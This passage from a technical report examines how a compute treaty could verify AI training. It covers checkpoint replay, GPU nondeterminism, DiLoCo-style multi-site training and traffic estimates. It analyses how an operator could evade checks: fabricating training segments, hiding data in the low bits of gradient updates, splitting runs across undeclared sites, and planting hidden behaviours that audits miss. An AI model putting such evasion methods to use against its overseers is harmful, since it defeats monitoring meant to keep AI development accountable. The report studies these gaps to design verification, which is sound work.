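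These networks had at most 500,000 parameters, so the experiment supports the statistics but says little about cost. For the 100-billion-parameter example, suppose that each step processes 10 million tokens, which makes a million steps. With a common optimiser, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes. To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is 1% fake, the verifier needs about 300 segments. The last column assumes a facility with 256 GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

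| Steps per segment | Storage for checkpoints | Share of the run repeated | Time to re-run 300 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 petabytes | 30% | 200 days |
| 100 | 12 petabytes | 3% | 20 days |
| 10 | 120 petabytes | 0.3% | 2 days |

Short segments are clearly better value. At the drive prices used for inference records, 120 petabytes of storage would cost about €2 million. But even the option in the table that needs the least computing takes nearly 5,000 times as much as the day's inference checks described earlier.

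Saving such large checkpoints so often could slow training. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having network switches copy the gradients to a separate cluster of ordinary processors, which applies them to its own copy of the model. At the same checkpoint frequency, training ran 1.3 to 6.5 times as fast as with other checkpointing systems. Checkmate is meant for crash recovery, but a prover could use it to keep the model's state after every step.

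Sampling is unlikely to find a single altered segment. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of picking any particular segment was between 1.5% and 12%, and it is 0.3% if the verifier checks 300 segments out of 100,000. This is a minor problem for enforcing a limit on total computation, because a cheat would have to falsify a large part of the run to gain much, but a serious one if the verifier is looking for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model in a few steps.

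The prover must also commit to the whole run before it learns which segments the verifier has chosen. If the verifier announced its choices during training, the prover could fabricate everything after the last chosen segment.

### Why an honest re-run of training can differ

Rounding differences cause more trouble in training than in inference, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A tiny difference in one step changes the next gradient, and the original run and the rerun used to check it drift apart. Starting each check from a saved checkpoint means that drift accumulates only over the segment being checked.

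In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software and random seed and with the software's deterministic settings switched on. Over the full run the models drifted apart, finishing with accuracies from 89.9% to 90.7%. The cause is again the order of addition, which differs between types of GPU.

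Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between GPUs by computing with more digits than the model needs and rounding after each operation. This fails when a value lies almost exactly between two rounded values, because one GPU may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in these close cases, and the checker copies the choice. With this method, they reproduced training exactly across all three GPU types, for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

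Repeating the whole run to check it would be too expensive for a treaty, but exact matching makes disputes easier to settle. If two parties disagree about the final weights, they can compare hashes of their checkpoints at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. Gensyn's *Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within one step, so the referee has almost nothing to recompute. It also includes RepOps, a software library that makes different kinds of hardware produce identical results.

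Verification is easier when the verifier has the same type of GPU as the prover, because the standard software can force many operations to run in a fixed order. This usually slows them down, and it is not always the default. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran honest training segments and found that convolutions, an operation common in image models, did not repeat exactly on the GPU. The worst honest re-run missed its target by about 8% of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest honest error, which was loose enough for one partly fabricated segment to pass.

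### Accepting small differences

Instead of requiring an exact replay, a checker can measure how much honest runs differ and reject anything beyond that. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune (further train) an existing model. The checker re-runs a segment of the training, then uses the same batch of data to compute one gradient from its own final weights and another from the prover's. It compares the differences between the two gradients with those from honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

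In the segments they checked, this test caught every attack they tried, including skipping a tenth of each batch and secretly using lower precision. It also withstood an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change particular outputs while staying within them. Under an older test, based on the overall distance between the weights, all of these targeted attacks succeeded on the language model Qwen3-4B when segments were 2,000 steps long.

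The reported overhead is also low. When a committee of five re-ran 5% of the segments, checking added 14.3% to the computing needed for training. Checkpoints for a million steps took up 46 gibibytes. These figures come from training only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, with a simple optimiser that keeps no running averages. Training a whole model with a typical optimiser would require far larger checkpoints.

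A tolerance also suits a paying customer better than a treaty verifier. The customer wants to know that the provider did the work and did not tamper with the model. The treaty verifier also has to worry about hidden messages, and any tolerated difference in the finished weights could contain one. Replaying the final segment exactly, in addition to the randomly chosen segments, would make it much harder to hide data in those weights.

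### Is training too "stateful" to check?

In the comments on Cankaya's system overview, a critic argued that exact replay is too burdensome for developers. Every part of the software, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline, would have to behave identically each time, and any update could break this without anyone noticing. The critic said this burden would fall on permitted and forbidden work alike and encourage operators to move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied by citing the inference tests described earlier and added that developers have their own reasons to want identical results, such as keeping training stable.

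The critic conceded the point for inference but not for training. The critic wrote that training steps are "stateful", meaning each depends on the ones before it, so "there's no cheap sampled re-check to fall back on". Elsewhere in the comments, Cankaya agreed that verifying training is a very different problem, and suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

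A verifier can start in the middle of a run because a checkpoint contains the state that the next step depends on, as experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and Su and colleagues show. The claim about sampling is therefore too strong. Needing that state does make checking more expensive, since the prover has to keep petabytes of checkpoints and the facility needs a sizeable cluster of GPUs. But repeating 0.3% of the run costs little compared with the run itself.

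The critic's objection about determinism is stronger. Published demonstrations of exact replay in training involve small models, and replaying a large run also requires matching the order in which thousands of chips combined their gradients. The checking facility could do this without thousands of chips of its own, by computing each model copy's gradient in turn and adding them in the order the prover recorded. But nobody has published a demonstration of this for a frontier-scale run.

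The critic also warned that if the system often flags honest work, a cheat can keep its violations small enough to be mistaken for false alarms. The critic was discussing AI agents that judge whether a workload follows the rules, but the warning applies equally to numerical tolerances. When Su and colleagues reused their tolerances with different data, settings or GPUs, the check wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If errors were independent, an honest prover facing 300 checks would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and a 96% chance at the worst. Exact replay would avoid false alarms except when genuine faults occur.

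Audits of finished models are a weak substitute in the meantime. The critic thought ambiguity would be worst in these audits, and Su and colleagues provide some support for that view. They altered the training of two models so that each gave a chosen wrong answer in ten selected cases. All the alterations worked, yet accuracy on the standard tests changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An audit might catch a dangerous ability that the auditors know to look for, but it would be much less useful for finding a hidden behaviour or establishing how much computation went into the model.

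Starting with inference still makes sense because the tools for it are closer to ready. Internal taps could provide some evidence about training before exact replay works, since regular, heavy traffic between groups of chips suggests that a large run is under way.

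## How training is spread across several sites

When two sites share a training run, the updates they exchange cross each site's network boundary. Cankaya and colleagues treat a company's links to its other facilities as external, so a private fibre between two campuses would need a gateway at each end. The amount of data those gateways would have to record depends largely on how often the sites synchronise, which developers can now vary by a factor of several hundred.

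### Three arrangements

A company can connect its campuses with private fibre and synchronise them at every step. The training is then mathematically the same as at a single site, but the gradients travel further. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025), Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The AI news site Aigazine reports that Nvidia's test ran at over 96% of normal speed.

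The same company could instead use low-communication training, in which its campuses synchronise only occasionally. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing internet connections between data centres can provide roughly that speed.

The third arrangement is decentralised training over the internet, on machines that belong to many independent owners. Most people picture this when they hear "decentralised training", according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), although the linked campuses of Google and Microsoft have far more computing power. Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates the cases by control, and calls training "distributed" if a central entity coordinates the distant chips.

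Some training runs are hard to classify. If one guarded fence surrounds all the buildings used to train Gemini 2.5, a verifier can treat them as a single site and the gradients sent between them as internal traffic. If a public road runs between the buildings, the same cables cross two site boundaries. When a developer rents chips from three cloud companies, the machines have several owners, but one party still directs the run and can declare it. Kryś and colleagues also mention a hypothetical reverse case, in which several parties put their chips in one place. A verifier could check that run as single-site training because ownership doesn't affect where the cables go.

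Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores, is another awkward case. One site can update the weights while others only generate answers. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large project to go to such work and to producing synthetic training data, since both are easier to spread across sites. This is still multi-site training, but the sites exchange weights and text instead of gradients.

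### The DiLoCo algorithm

Much of the work on low-communication training builds on DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Suppose there are K copies of a model, one at each site, and all start from the same weights θ. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe a round of training as follows:

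1. Each copy takes H training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary optimiser, which DiLoCo's developers call the *inner* optimiser.
2. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the shared starting point, which gives the change Δ(k) = θ − θ(k).
3. The sites average these changes: Δ̄ = (Δ(1) + … + Δ(K)) / K.
4. An *outer* optimiser treats Δ̄ as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting weights. In the simplest form, θ(new) = θ − η × Δ̄, where η is the outer step size.
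5. Every copy adopts θ(new) and begins the next round. It keeps its own inner optimiser state.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and, after H steps, one copy has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94, the changes are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. With η = 1, the new value is 0.92, which is the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser normally also has *momentum*, meaning that it adds in a fading total of the changes from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

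The theory behind step 4 is incomplete, because Δ̄ is generally not the gradient of any function. DiLoCo also differs from gradient compression in that each copy updates its own weights between exchanges, and the final weights differ from those that ordinary training on the same data would have produced.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo leaves the link between sites idle for H steps, then sends changes to every parameter at once while the chips wait. Charles and colleagues simulated this for a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed a link of about 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34. DiLoCo exchanged data a hundredth as often but still needed about a tenth of the bandwidth, because each exchange had to finish within a few minutes.

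Douillard and colleagues addressed this in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). They divide the parameters into fragments and synchronise each fragment every H steps, but at staggered times, so the traffic is fairly steady. The copies continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge the averaged version a few steps later. They also send each number using fewer bits.

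*Streaming DiLoCo* recommends a delay of at most five steps, since longer delays hurt the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the five-step delay without dividing the model into fragments. The loss spiked at each merge, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Sending small pieces seems to make the delay tolerable.

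Streaming DiLoCo still keeps all the copies in step, so one broken or slow site delays the rest. A team at Google removed this constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each copy, which the team calls a learner, trains without ever waiting for the others. A central program, the *syncer*, holds the official version of the weights. When a fragment is due, the syncer

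- waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, which can be as few as one;
- allows a short grace period for others to join;
- collects the fragment from each learner that reported and averages the versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data in fewer steps;
- applies the outer optimiser and sends the result back.

A learner that has been offline catches up when it returns. Most of the experiments used 24 fragments, with one sent at every step and the result arriving two steps later.

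The syncer runs on ordinary processors. A site with no AI chips at all could therefore hold the complete model and coordinate the run.

Decoupled DiLoCo tested its design by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop and re-add groups of chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these conditions averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. The team trained real models on thousands of chips and simulated only the failures.

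When the learners ran at different speeds and the syncer did not wait for the slower ones, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period raised it to 37.0.

Learners can also join partway through training. One experiment started with four learners and at times ran sixteen, which cut the training time to 62% of the original for the same total computation. An operator could use spare chips at distant sites for a few hours at a time this way, so the participating sites might change from day to day.

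### How much traffic this takes

For a model with P parameters, the average traffic per copy is about

2Pb / (cHt)

where b is the number of bytes per parameter before compression, c is the compression factor and t is the length of a training step in seconds. The 2 is there because each copy sends one update and receives one average.

In the earlier example, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes a million steps over 90 days, so each step lasts 7.8 seconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, with no compression and an exchange at every step, each copy has about 410 gigabits per second of traffic. With H = 100 and fourfold compression, this falls to about 1 gigabit per second. Faster chips raise this figure because they shorten t.

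The exact factor depends on how the sites exchange their updates. If they pass data around a ring instead of through a central machine, each site sends 2(K − 1)/K times the size of an update and receives the same amount. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, work this out for three clusters and 100 billion parameters at 4 bytes each:

2 × 2/3 × 400 gigabytes ≈ 533 gigabytes per round

Sending this over a 1-gigabit link would take about 71 minutes. If each step takes one second, 500 local steps take about 8 minutes, so the chips would be idle most of the time. At this link speed, the operator has to compress the updates as well as use a large H.

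DiLoCoX compresses the model changes that sites exchange in two ways. It approximates each table of changes with a simpler one that takes fewer numbers to describe, then stores those numbers with fewer bits. It also sends each round's changes during the next round of training and applies them one round late. With these methods, Qi and colleagues trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit links, 357 times as fast as with uncompressed exchanges at every step. They describe the harm to the model as negligible. The speed-up is less impressive than it sounds, since nobody would choose to run uncompressed training on such a slow network.

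### What happens to the model's quality

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on what DiLoCo costs in quality. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with many different settings, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. H was 30 throughout. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same amount of data, and a positive number means a worse model:

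| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no run |

A 1.1% higher loss at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to wasting about 20% of the computation, according to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training. The 0.3% higher loss at 10 billion parameters is equivalent to wasting about 6%. An operator with a strong reason to use several sites would probably accept either.

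The penalty shrinks as models grow, and Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. The results for two copies support this. With four copies, the fitted curves predict that DiLoCo will overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but it was still 0.3% behind at 10 billion, no better than at 2.4 billion. This could be because the largest models were tuned less thoroughly, or the advantage may level off with more than a couple of sites.

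Charles and colleagues tried values of H up to 300 and found that longer intervals between exchanges made the models somewhat worse, though the effect was smaller for larger models. The exception was H = 1, which gave the worst results of all. They also trained some of the smaller models on up to 16 times the standard amount of data, as developers often do, and the comparison with ordinary training hardly changed.

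All of this evidence comes from small runs. Training each 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be more than 8,000 times as large.

### What has been trained over the internet

The largest internet runs have gone further than these experiments:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 groups of 8 H100 GPUs |
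| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 contributors at a time, most with 8 B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with H = 100 and sent each number in 8 bits. Only approved participants could join. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes between synchronisations, which took 8.3 minutes each, so they were computing 82% of the time. The model was weak for its size. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, while Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B, trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

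Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B. A validator program tested whether contributors' updates improved the model on small samples of data, and chose which to include. Contributors trained for 30 steps between exchanges (H = 30) and compressed their updates about 146-fold. From each block of 4,096 changes, a contributor sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The contributor saved the rest and added them to the next round's changes, so small but consistent changes were eventually sent.

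Contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time and then synchronised in 70 seconds on average, which kept their GPUs busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say connections were limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But one compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Each contributor also had to download everyone else's update, whereas standard DiLoCo would send it a single average. The real connections were probably faster than the stated limits, so the run is weaker evidence about very slow links than it first appears.

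On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above Llama 2 70B at 65.6% and LLM360's K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, at 65.5%. It did slightly worse than both on several other tests. All three are far behind current models, and they differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate how much training over the internet lowers performance. Covenant-72B's scores do show that the method can produce a working model of this size. This was not guaranteed, since Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter internet model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored no better than guessing on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' measurements.

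In both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, each contributor needed enough GPUs to hold the whole model. *Agora* (2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement by dividing the model's layers among contributors, who pass intermediate results to one another over the internet. This would normally need far too much bandwidth, so the method restricts the results to a form that takes about a hundredth of the data. Its developers used it to train Pluralis-8B, and over 40 days the training loss stayed close to that of a comparable run in a data centre. The traffic formula above does not cover these intermediate results, because their volume depends on how much text the model processes.

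*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) gives each section of a model its own training objective, so a machine can train one section without waiting for the others. The resulting language model came close to an ordinary one in quality, but it was tiny, and whether the approach works at a useful scale is unknown.

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, but it remains far from the frontier. It would take 200 such runs to reach 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4, the largest run known in late 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap is mostly due to hardware, since about 160 GPUs is a very small cluster by commercial standards. A company with two large campuses would not have this problem, so the internet runs are little evidence of how far training across such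 campuses could scale.

### Do frontier developers need several sites?

The main argument for spreading training across several sites is about electricity. Epoch AI has forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and few places can supply that much. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI therefore designed a 10-gigawatt run that would use the spare capacity of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the sites, which would synchronise at every training step.

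The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, and the run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations over 100 days. Each step would last about 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second of this for exchanging gradients, so the network adds at most five days to the run. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. The rest of the quarter-second is for sending the data, which requires 6 petabits per second in each direction between neighbouring sites. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A company with this budget would not need DiLoCo.

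Several developers have already trained models across multiple data centres. Slides by Kryś, Sharma and Egan give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google also used several data centres for the first Gemini model, though how many and how far apart is unclear. The same article quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Microsoft has said that it wants to support training across distant regions.

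Even so, Epoch AI thinks companies would prefer one large campus. Multi-site runs have more points of failure and are harder to engineer, and each site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need more communication than the links between sites could carry. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread computing across several only when they want more than 10 gigawatts.

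Cankaya thinks larger clusters will remove the need for multi-site training. The earlier estimate that one planned rack of 576 GPUs could train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026 gives this view some support. So does a recent disclosure from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

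A single site can easily handle a run of that size. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, the rate assumed earlier for a checking facility, a site with 200,000 GPUs would finish it in about two weeks. Ten times as much computation would take less than five months. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would take the same site about 20 years. The case for multiple sites therefore depends heavily on whether developers will want runs hundreds of times larger than most of Anthropic's.

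They might, because Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all of them. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, who may need more computing for a similar result. Better algorithms do not necessarily make runs smaller, because a developer can use the same amount of computing to train a stronger model.

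For now, frontier developers seem to use several sites because it is convenient, or because their chips and power are in different places. An agreement that limited the size of each site, or monitored only the large ones, could give them a stronger reason. An operator could get around it by dividing a run among smaller sites, some of which the verifier might not know about.

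## What crosses the links between sites

Cankaya calls multi-site training a "tricky edge case" for any system in which a verifier has to account for everything that enters and leaves a site. The sites exchange an extreme amount of data, and the links between them are hard to secure. The volume threatens premise 2, that the traffic is small enough to record and store. The difficulty of securing the links weakens premise 1, that all traffic passes a tap, because a tap cannot detect what happens to data further along the cable. Premise 4, that whatever the operator could still hide is too small to matter, is also harder to meet, because a model update has far more room for hidden data than a text answer.

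Most of the traffic is gradients, or the compressed updates that replace them. Scher and Thiergart quote Google's account of training Gemini across several data centres. Google split each copy of the model among chips within one "superpod" of 4,096 chips, and only the gradients had to travel between superpods. Occasionally a whole model also crosses. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a learner that returns after a long failure copies its state from another learner.

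### A worked example

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, one gradient fills 1.342 terabytes. Suppose that two sites train such a model together, that each site adds up its own chips' gradients before sending anything, and that a training step takes 10 seconds. At every step, each site sends 1.342 terabytes and receives as much again. Without compression, this comes to

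2 × 1.342 terabytes / 10 seconds ≈ 268 gigabytes per second ≈ 2.1 terabits per second

or 23 petabytes a day. If the sites synchronise only once every 500 steps (H = 500), the average falls to 4.3 gigabits per second, or 46 terabytes a day. Half of this traffic goes in each direction. If many sites passed their gradients around a ring, each would send and receive nearly twice as much.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training produces about 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. They compare gradient traffic with the output of a group of 72 GPUs answering requests, which is about 1.4 megabytes per second at 2 bytes per token. The gap is much smaller at a site's boundary, because inference traffic grows with the number of chips, whereas a training site can send one combined gradient however many chips it has. Inference services also add a couple of hundred bytes of formatting to each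 token. The 200,000-GPU site described earlier therefore sends out about 600 gigabits per second when it answers requests, more than half of the 1.07 terabits per second that each training site sends when it synchronises at every step. With H = 500, a training site sends only about 1/280 as much as the inference site.

In experiments, low-communication training can cut traffic substantially. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two machines with two GPUs each. Ordinary training moved over 10 terabytes between the machines, while DiLoCo with H = 500 moved about 100 gigabytes. The 1-gigabit links that Qi and colleagues used for their 107-billion-parameter model can carry at most 10.8 terabytes a day in each direction.

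### Hashing, storing and checking

Hashing the traffic, storing it and re-running the work behind it have separate costs. The table uses the same prices as the earlier one for inference. The last row is calculated for sites with 10,000 GPUs each and a checking facility with 256 equally fast ones.

| | Synchronising every step | Synchronising every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average traffic, both directions | 2.1 terabits per second | 4.3 gigabits per second |
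| Data per day | 23 petabytes | 46 terabytes |
| Hashing chips, at 400 gigabits per second each | 6 | 1 |
| 28-terabyte drives filled per day | about 830 (€410,000) | fewer than 2 (€830) |
| Time to re-run one site's update | 6.5 minutes | 2.3 days |

Hashing is affordable in both cases. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 13% of the circuitry on a $4,000 programmable chip can hash about 410 gigabits per second. The averages in the table can understate the capacity needed, because chips that synchronise at every step may sit idle until the exchange finishes, so the operator will want it to finish quickly. If the exchange has to fit into half a second, traffic peaks at 43 terabits per second. The $885,000 worth of taps that Cankaya and colleagues priced for a large inference site could handle 60 terabits per second.

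The gateway's delays could matter more than the hashing. If each gateway holds packets for up to 10 milliseconds, data that leaves through one gateway and enters through another could be delayed by up to 20 milliseconds. Between two sites, this would be negligible in a 10-second step. But in a ring of 23 sites, each piece of the gradient makes 44 hops, so the delays could add almost a second to every step. Low-communication training would be unaffected, because the chips can keep working while the data travels.

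The volume of traffic makes storage expensive. The two sites need only one archive between them, because each receives what the other sends. Even so, a 90-day run that synchronised at every step would fill about 75,000 drives, costing €37 million before servers, electricity or spare copies. By comparison, a year of answers from a 100,000-GPU inference site would fill 45,000 drives. A rich operator could afford to archive one such training run, but the cost grows with the size of the model. In the 72-trillion-parameter run that Epoch AI imagined, a single link between neighbouring sites would carry roughly 3 exabytes (3,000 petabytes) a day in each direction. Storing one direction would take more than 100,000 new drives every day.

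The prover could reduce the burden by keeping data for a limited time. Cankaya suggests this for traffic between chips and storage, where the operator might delete data once trusted devices had screened it. In the worked example, the verifier could choose its samples every day, and the prover could reuse the same roughly 830 drives. The verifier could not then recheck the deleted data months later with better software or a new suspicion. Alternatively, the prover could keep only checkpoints, if it could recompute each challenged gradient exactly.

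With H = 500, such compromises are unnecessary. All the traffic from the 90-day run would fit on about 150 drives costing €75,000, and compression would reduce both the number of drives and the cost. The objection about volume therefore applies to storing traffic from synchronous training, but hardly at all to low-communication training.

When sites synchronise less often, they leave a smaller record, but each item in it takes more computing to check. If they synchronise at every step, each gradient depends on 10 seconds of a site's work. If they synchronise every 500 steps (H = 500), each update depends on 83 minutes of a site's work, and a verifier who wants to explain the whole update has to re-run all 500 steps.

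### Why updates are harder to judge than text

An inspector, or a program inside the checking facility, can learn something from an answer by reading it. A question about cooking should get a reply about cooking, and a page of random characters would look suspicious. But an update is a list of 671 billion numbers, nearly all small and none meaningful alone. An update to a permitted model looks much like an update to a forbidden one with the same structure.

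Cankaya would have the operator label such data with the job, the training step and the layer of the model it belongs to. The labels would add almost nothing to the traffic, and they would save the verifier from searching for each captured piece among the enormous number of intermediate results in its own re-run. But a label is only the prover's claim, so the checking facility has to confirm it by recomputing the numbers from the declared model and data.

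If a gradient sent between sites exactly matched the verifier's recomputation, the verifier could rule out a message hidden in its digits. Without an exact match, the verifier would have difficulty detecting an encrypted message in the last digits, because both normally look like random noise.

Rinberg and colleagues cite two mathematical results that apply to hidden messages of any kind. First, a perfectly hidden message can carry no more information than the *entropy* of the traffic it hides in, which is a measure, in bits, of how unpredictable that traffic is. Second, if ordinary cryptography is possible at all, some method of hiding messages comes close to this limit, and no efficient test can detect it. A verifier therefore cannot rely on spotting strange-looking updates and has to make the updates predictable, by re-running the work or by restricting their format.

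In one respect, training traffic is easier to control than inference traffic. Customers send inference requests at unpredictable times, but the schedule in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* is fixed before training starts. The verifier could therefore prescribe the order of the parameters, the size of every packet and the time it leaves. Decoupled DiLoCo is less regular, because the syncer combines whichever learners report in time, and the operator could arrange for some to be late. With eight learners, the pattern of late reports would convey at most 8 bits per exchange, far less than could be hidden in the transmitted numbers themselves.

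### How much an update could hide

Cankaya's general rule is that hidden capacity equals the free bits in each message multiplied by the number of messages. Suppose that honest re-runs do not always agree on the last of the 16 bits in each number, so the verifier accepts either value. One update then has

671 billion × 1 bit ≈ 84 gigabytes

of capacity that the verifier cannot explain. This is arithmetic for the sake of illustration, not a measurement from a real run. It is also an upper bound for a tolerance of one bit, because it assumes that every last bit is free and that the operator can use them all without harming the training or failing a statistical test.

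At 84 gigabytes per update, the traffic is 67 gigabits per second if the sites synchronise at every step, and 134 megabits per second if they synchronise every 500 steps (H = 500). Both rates exceed the worst case for inference, which was 40 megabits per second with approximate re-execution at a 200,000-GPU site. A second model of the same size would fit in sixteen updates, so an operator could send one out in under three minutes when synchronising at every step, or in 22 hours with H = 500.

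Cankaya's threshold of 0.1% of an inference site's output is 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second for 100,000 GPUs. Even when the sites synchronise only once every 500 steps (H = 500), the bound is at least 40 times this threshold. To get below 3.2 megabits per second, the verifier could allow at most one free bit per 42 parameters at H = 500, or one per 21,000 if the sites synchronise at every step.

Some evidence suggests that a model can tolerate heavy tampering with its least significant bits. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (Mei and Stamp, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers could overwrite 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight without degrading the model. These were small, older models, and the researchers altered finished weights, not updates during training. An update sent at 16 bits per number has fewer bits to spare, and repeated tampering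 might disrupt later training steps.

A statistical check would leave the operator less freedom than the upper bound assumes, though how much less is unclear. Su and colleagues found that honest re-runs usually differ more early in training, so the room for hidden data may shrink as a run goes on. But an operator could choose which numbers differed without changing the overall spread of differences, and a test of the spread alone would not detect this.

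### What compression does to the hidden capacity

Compression removes much of the space in which an operator could hide data. *Streaming DiLoCo* reports no sign of worse training when the copies send each number in 4 bits, with one for the sign and three for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size. Neighbouring values in this format generally differ by a factor of two, so a tiny rounding difference rarely changes the value sent.

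Suppose an honest re-run reproduces every number in an update to within 0.1%. In a common 16-bit format, between a quarter and a half of the numbers would be close enough to a rounding boundary to round either way, which leaves room for roughly 20 to 40 gigabytes of hidden data. In the 4-bit format, only about 0.3% of the numbers would be that close, which leaves room for about 240 megabytes. With H = 500, that is 0.4 megabits per second, well below Cankaya's threshold. However, the 0.1% is an assumption, and a demanding one, because small differences can grow over 500 steps.

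Some methods go further and send only the largest changes. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduces one called SparseLoCo, which can also cut each number to 2 bits with results very close to those at full precision. At the compression used for Covenant-72B, a complete update to the 671-billion-parameter model would take up about 18 gigabytes, much less than the 84 gigabytes of unexplained capacity in the uncompressed update.

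But choosing which changes to send gives the operator a new way to hide information. When two changes are almost equally large, the operator could send either one and attribute the choice to rounding error. The verifier could close this channel by picking the positions at random, but in SparseLoCo's experiments, random positions made the model significantly worse. The verifier would instead have to re-run the work precisely enough to establish which changes were the largest.

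Compression therefore helps with premise 4 as well as premise 2, but it doesn't replace re-execution. A verifier that never re-runs the work can't tell a compressed update from 18 gigabytes of encrypted data.

### Custody of the links

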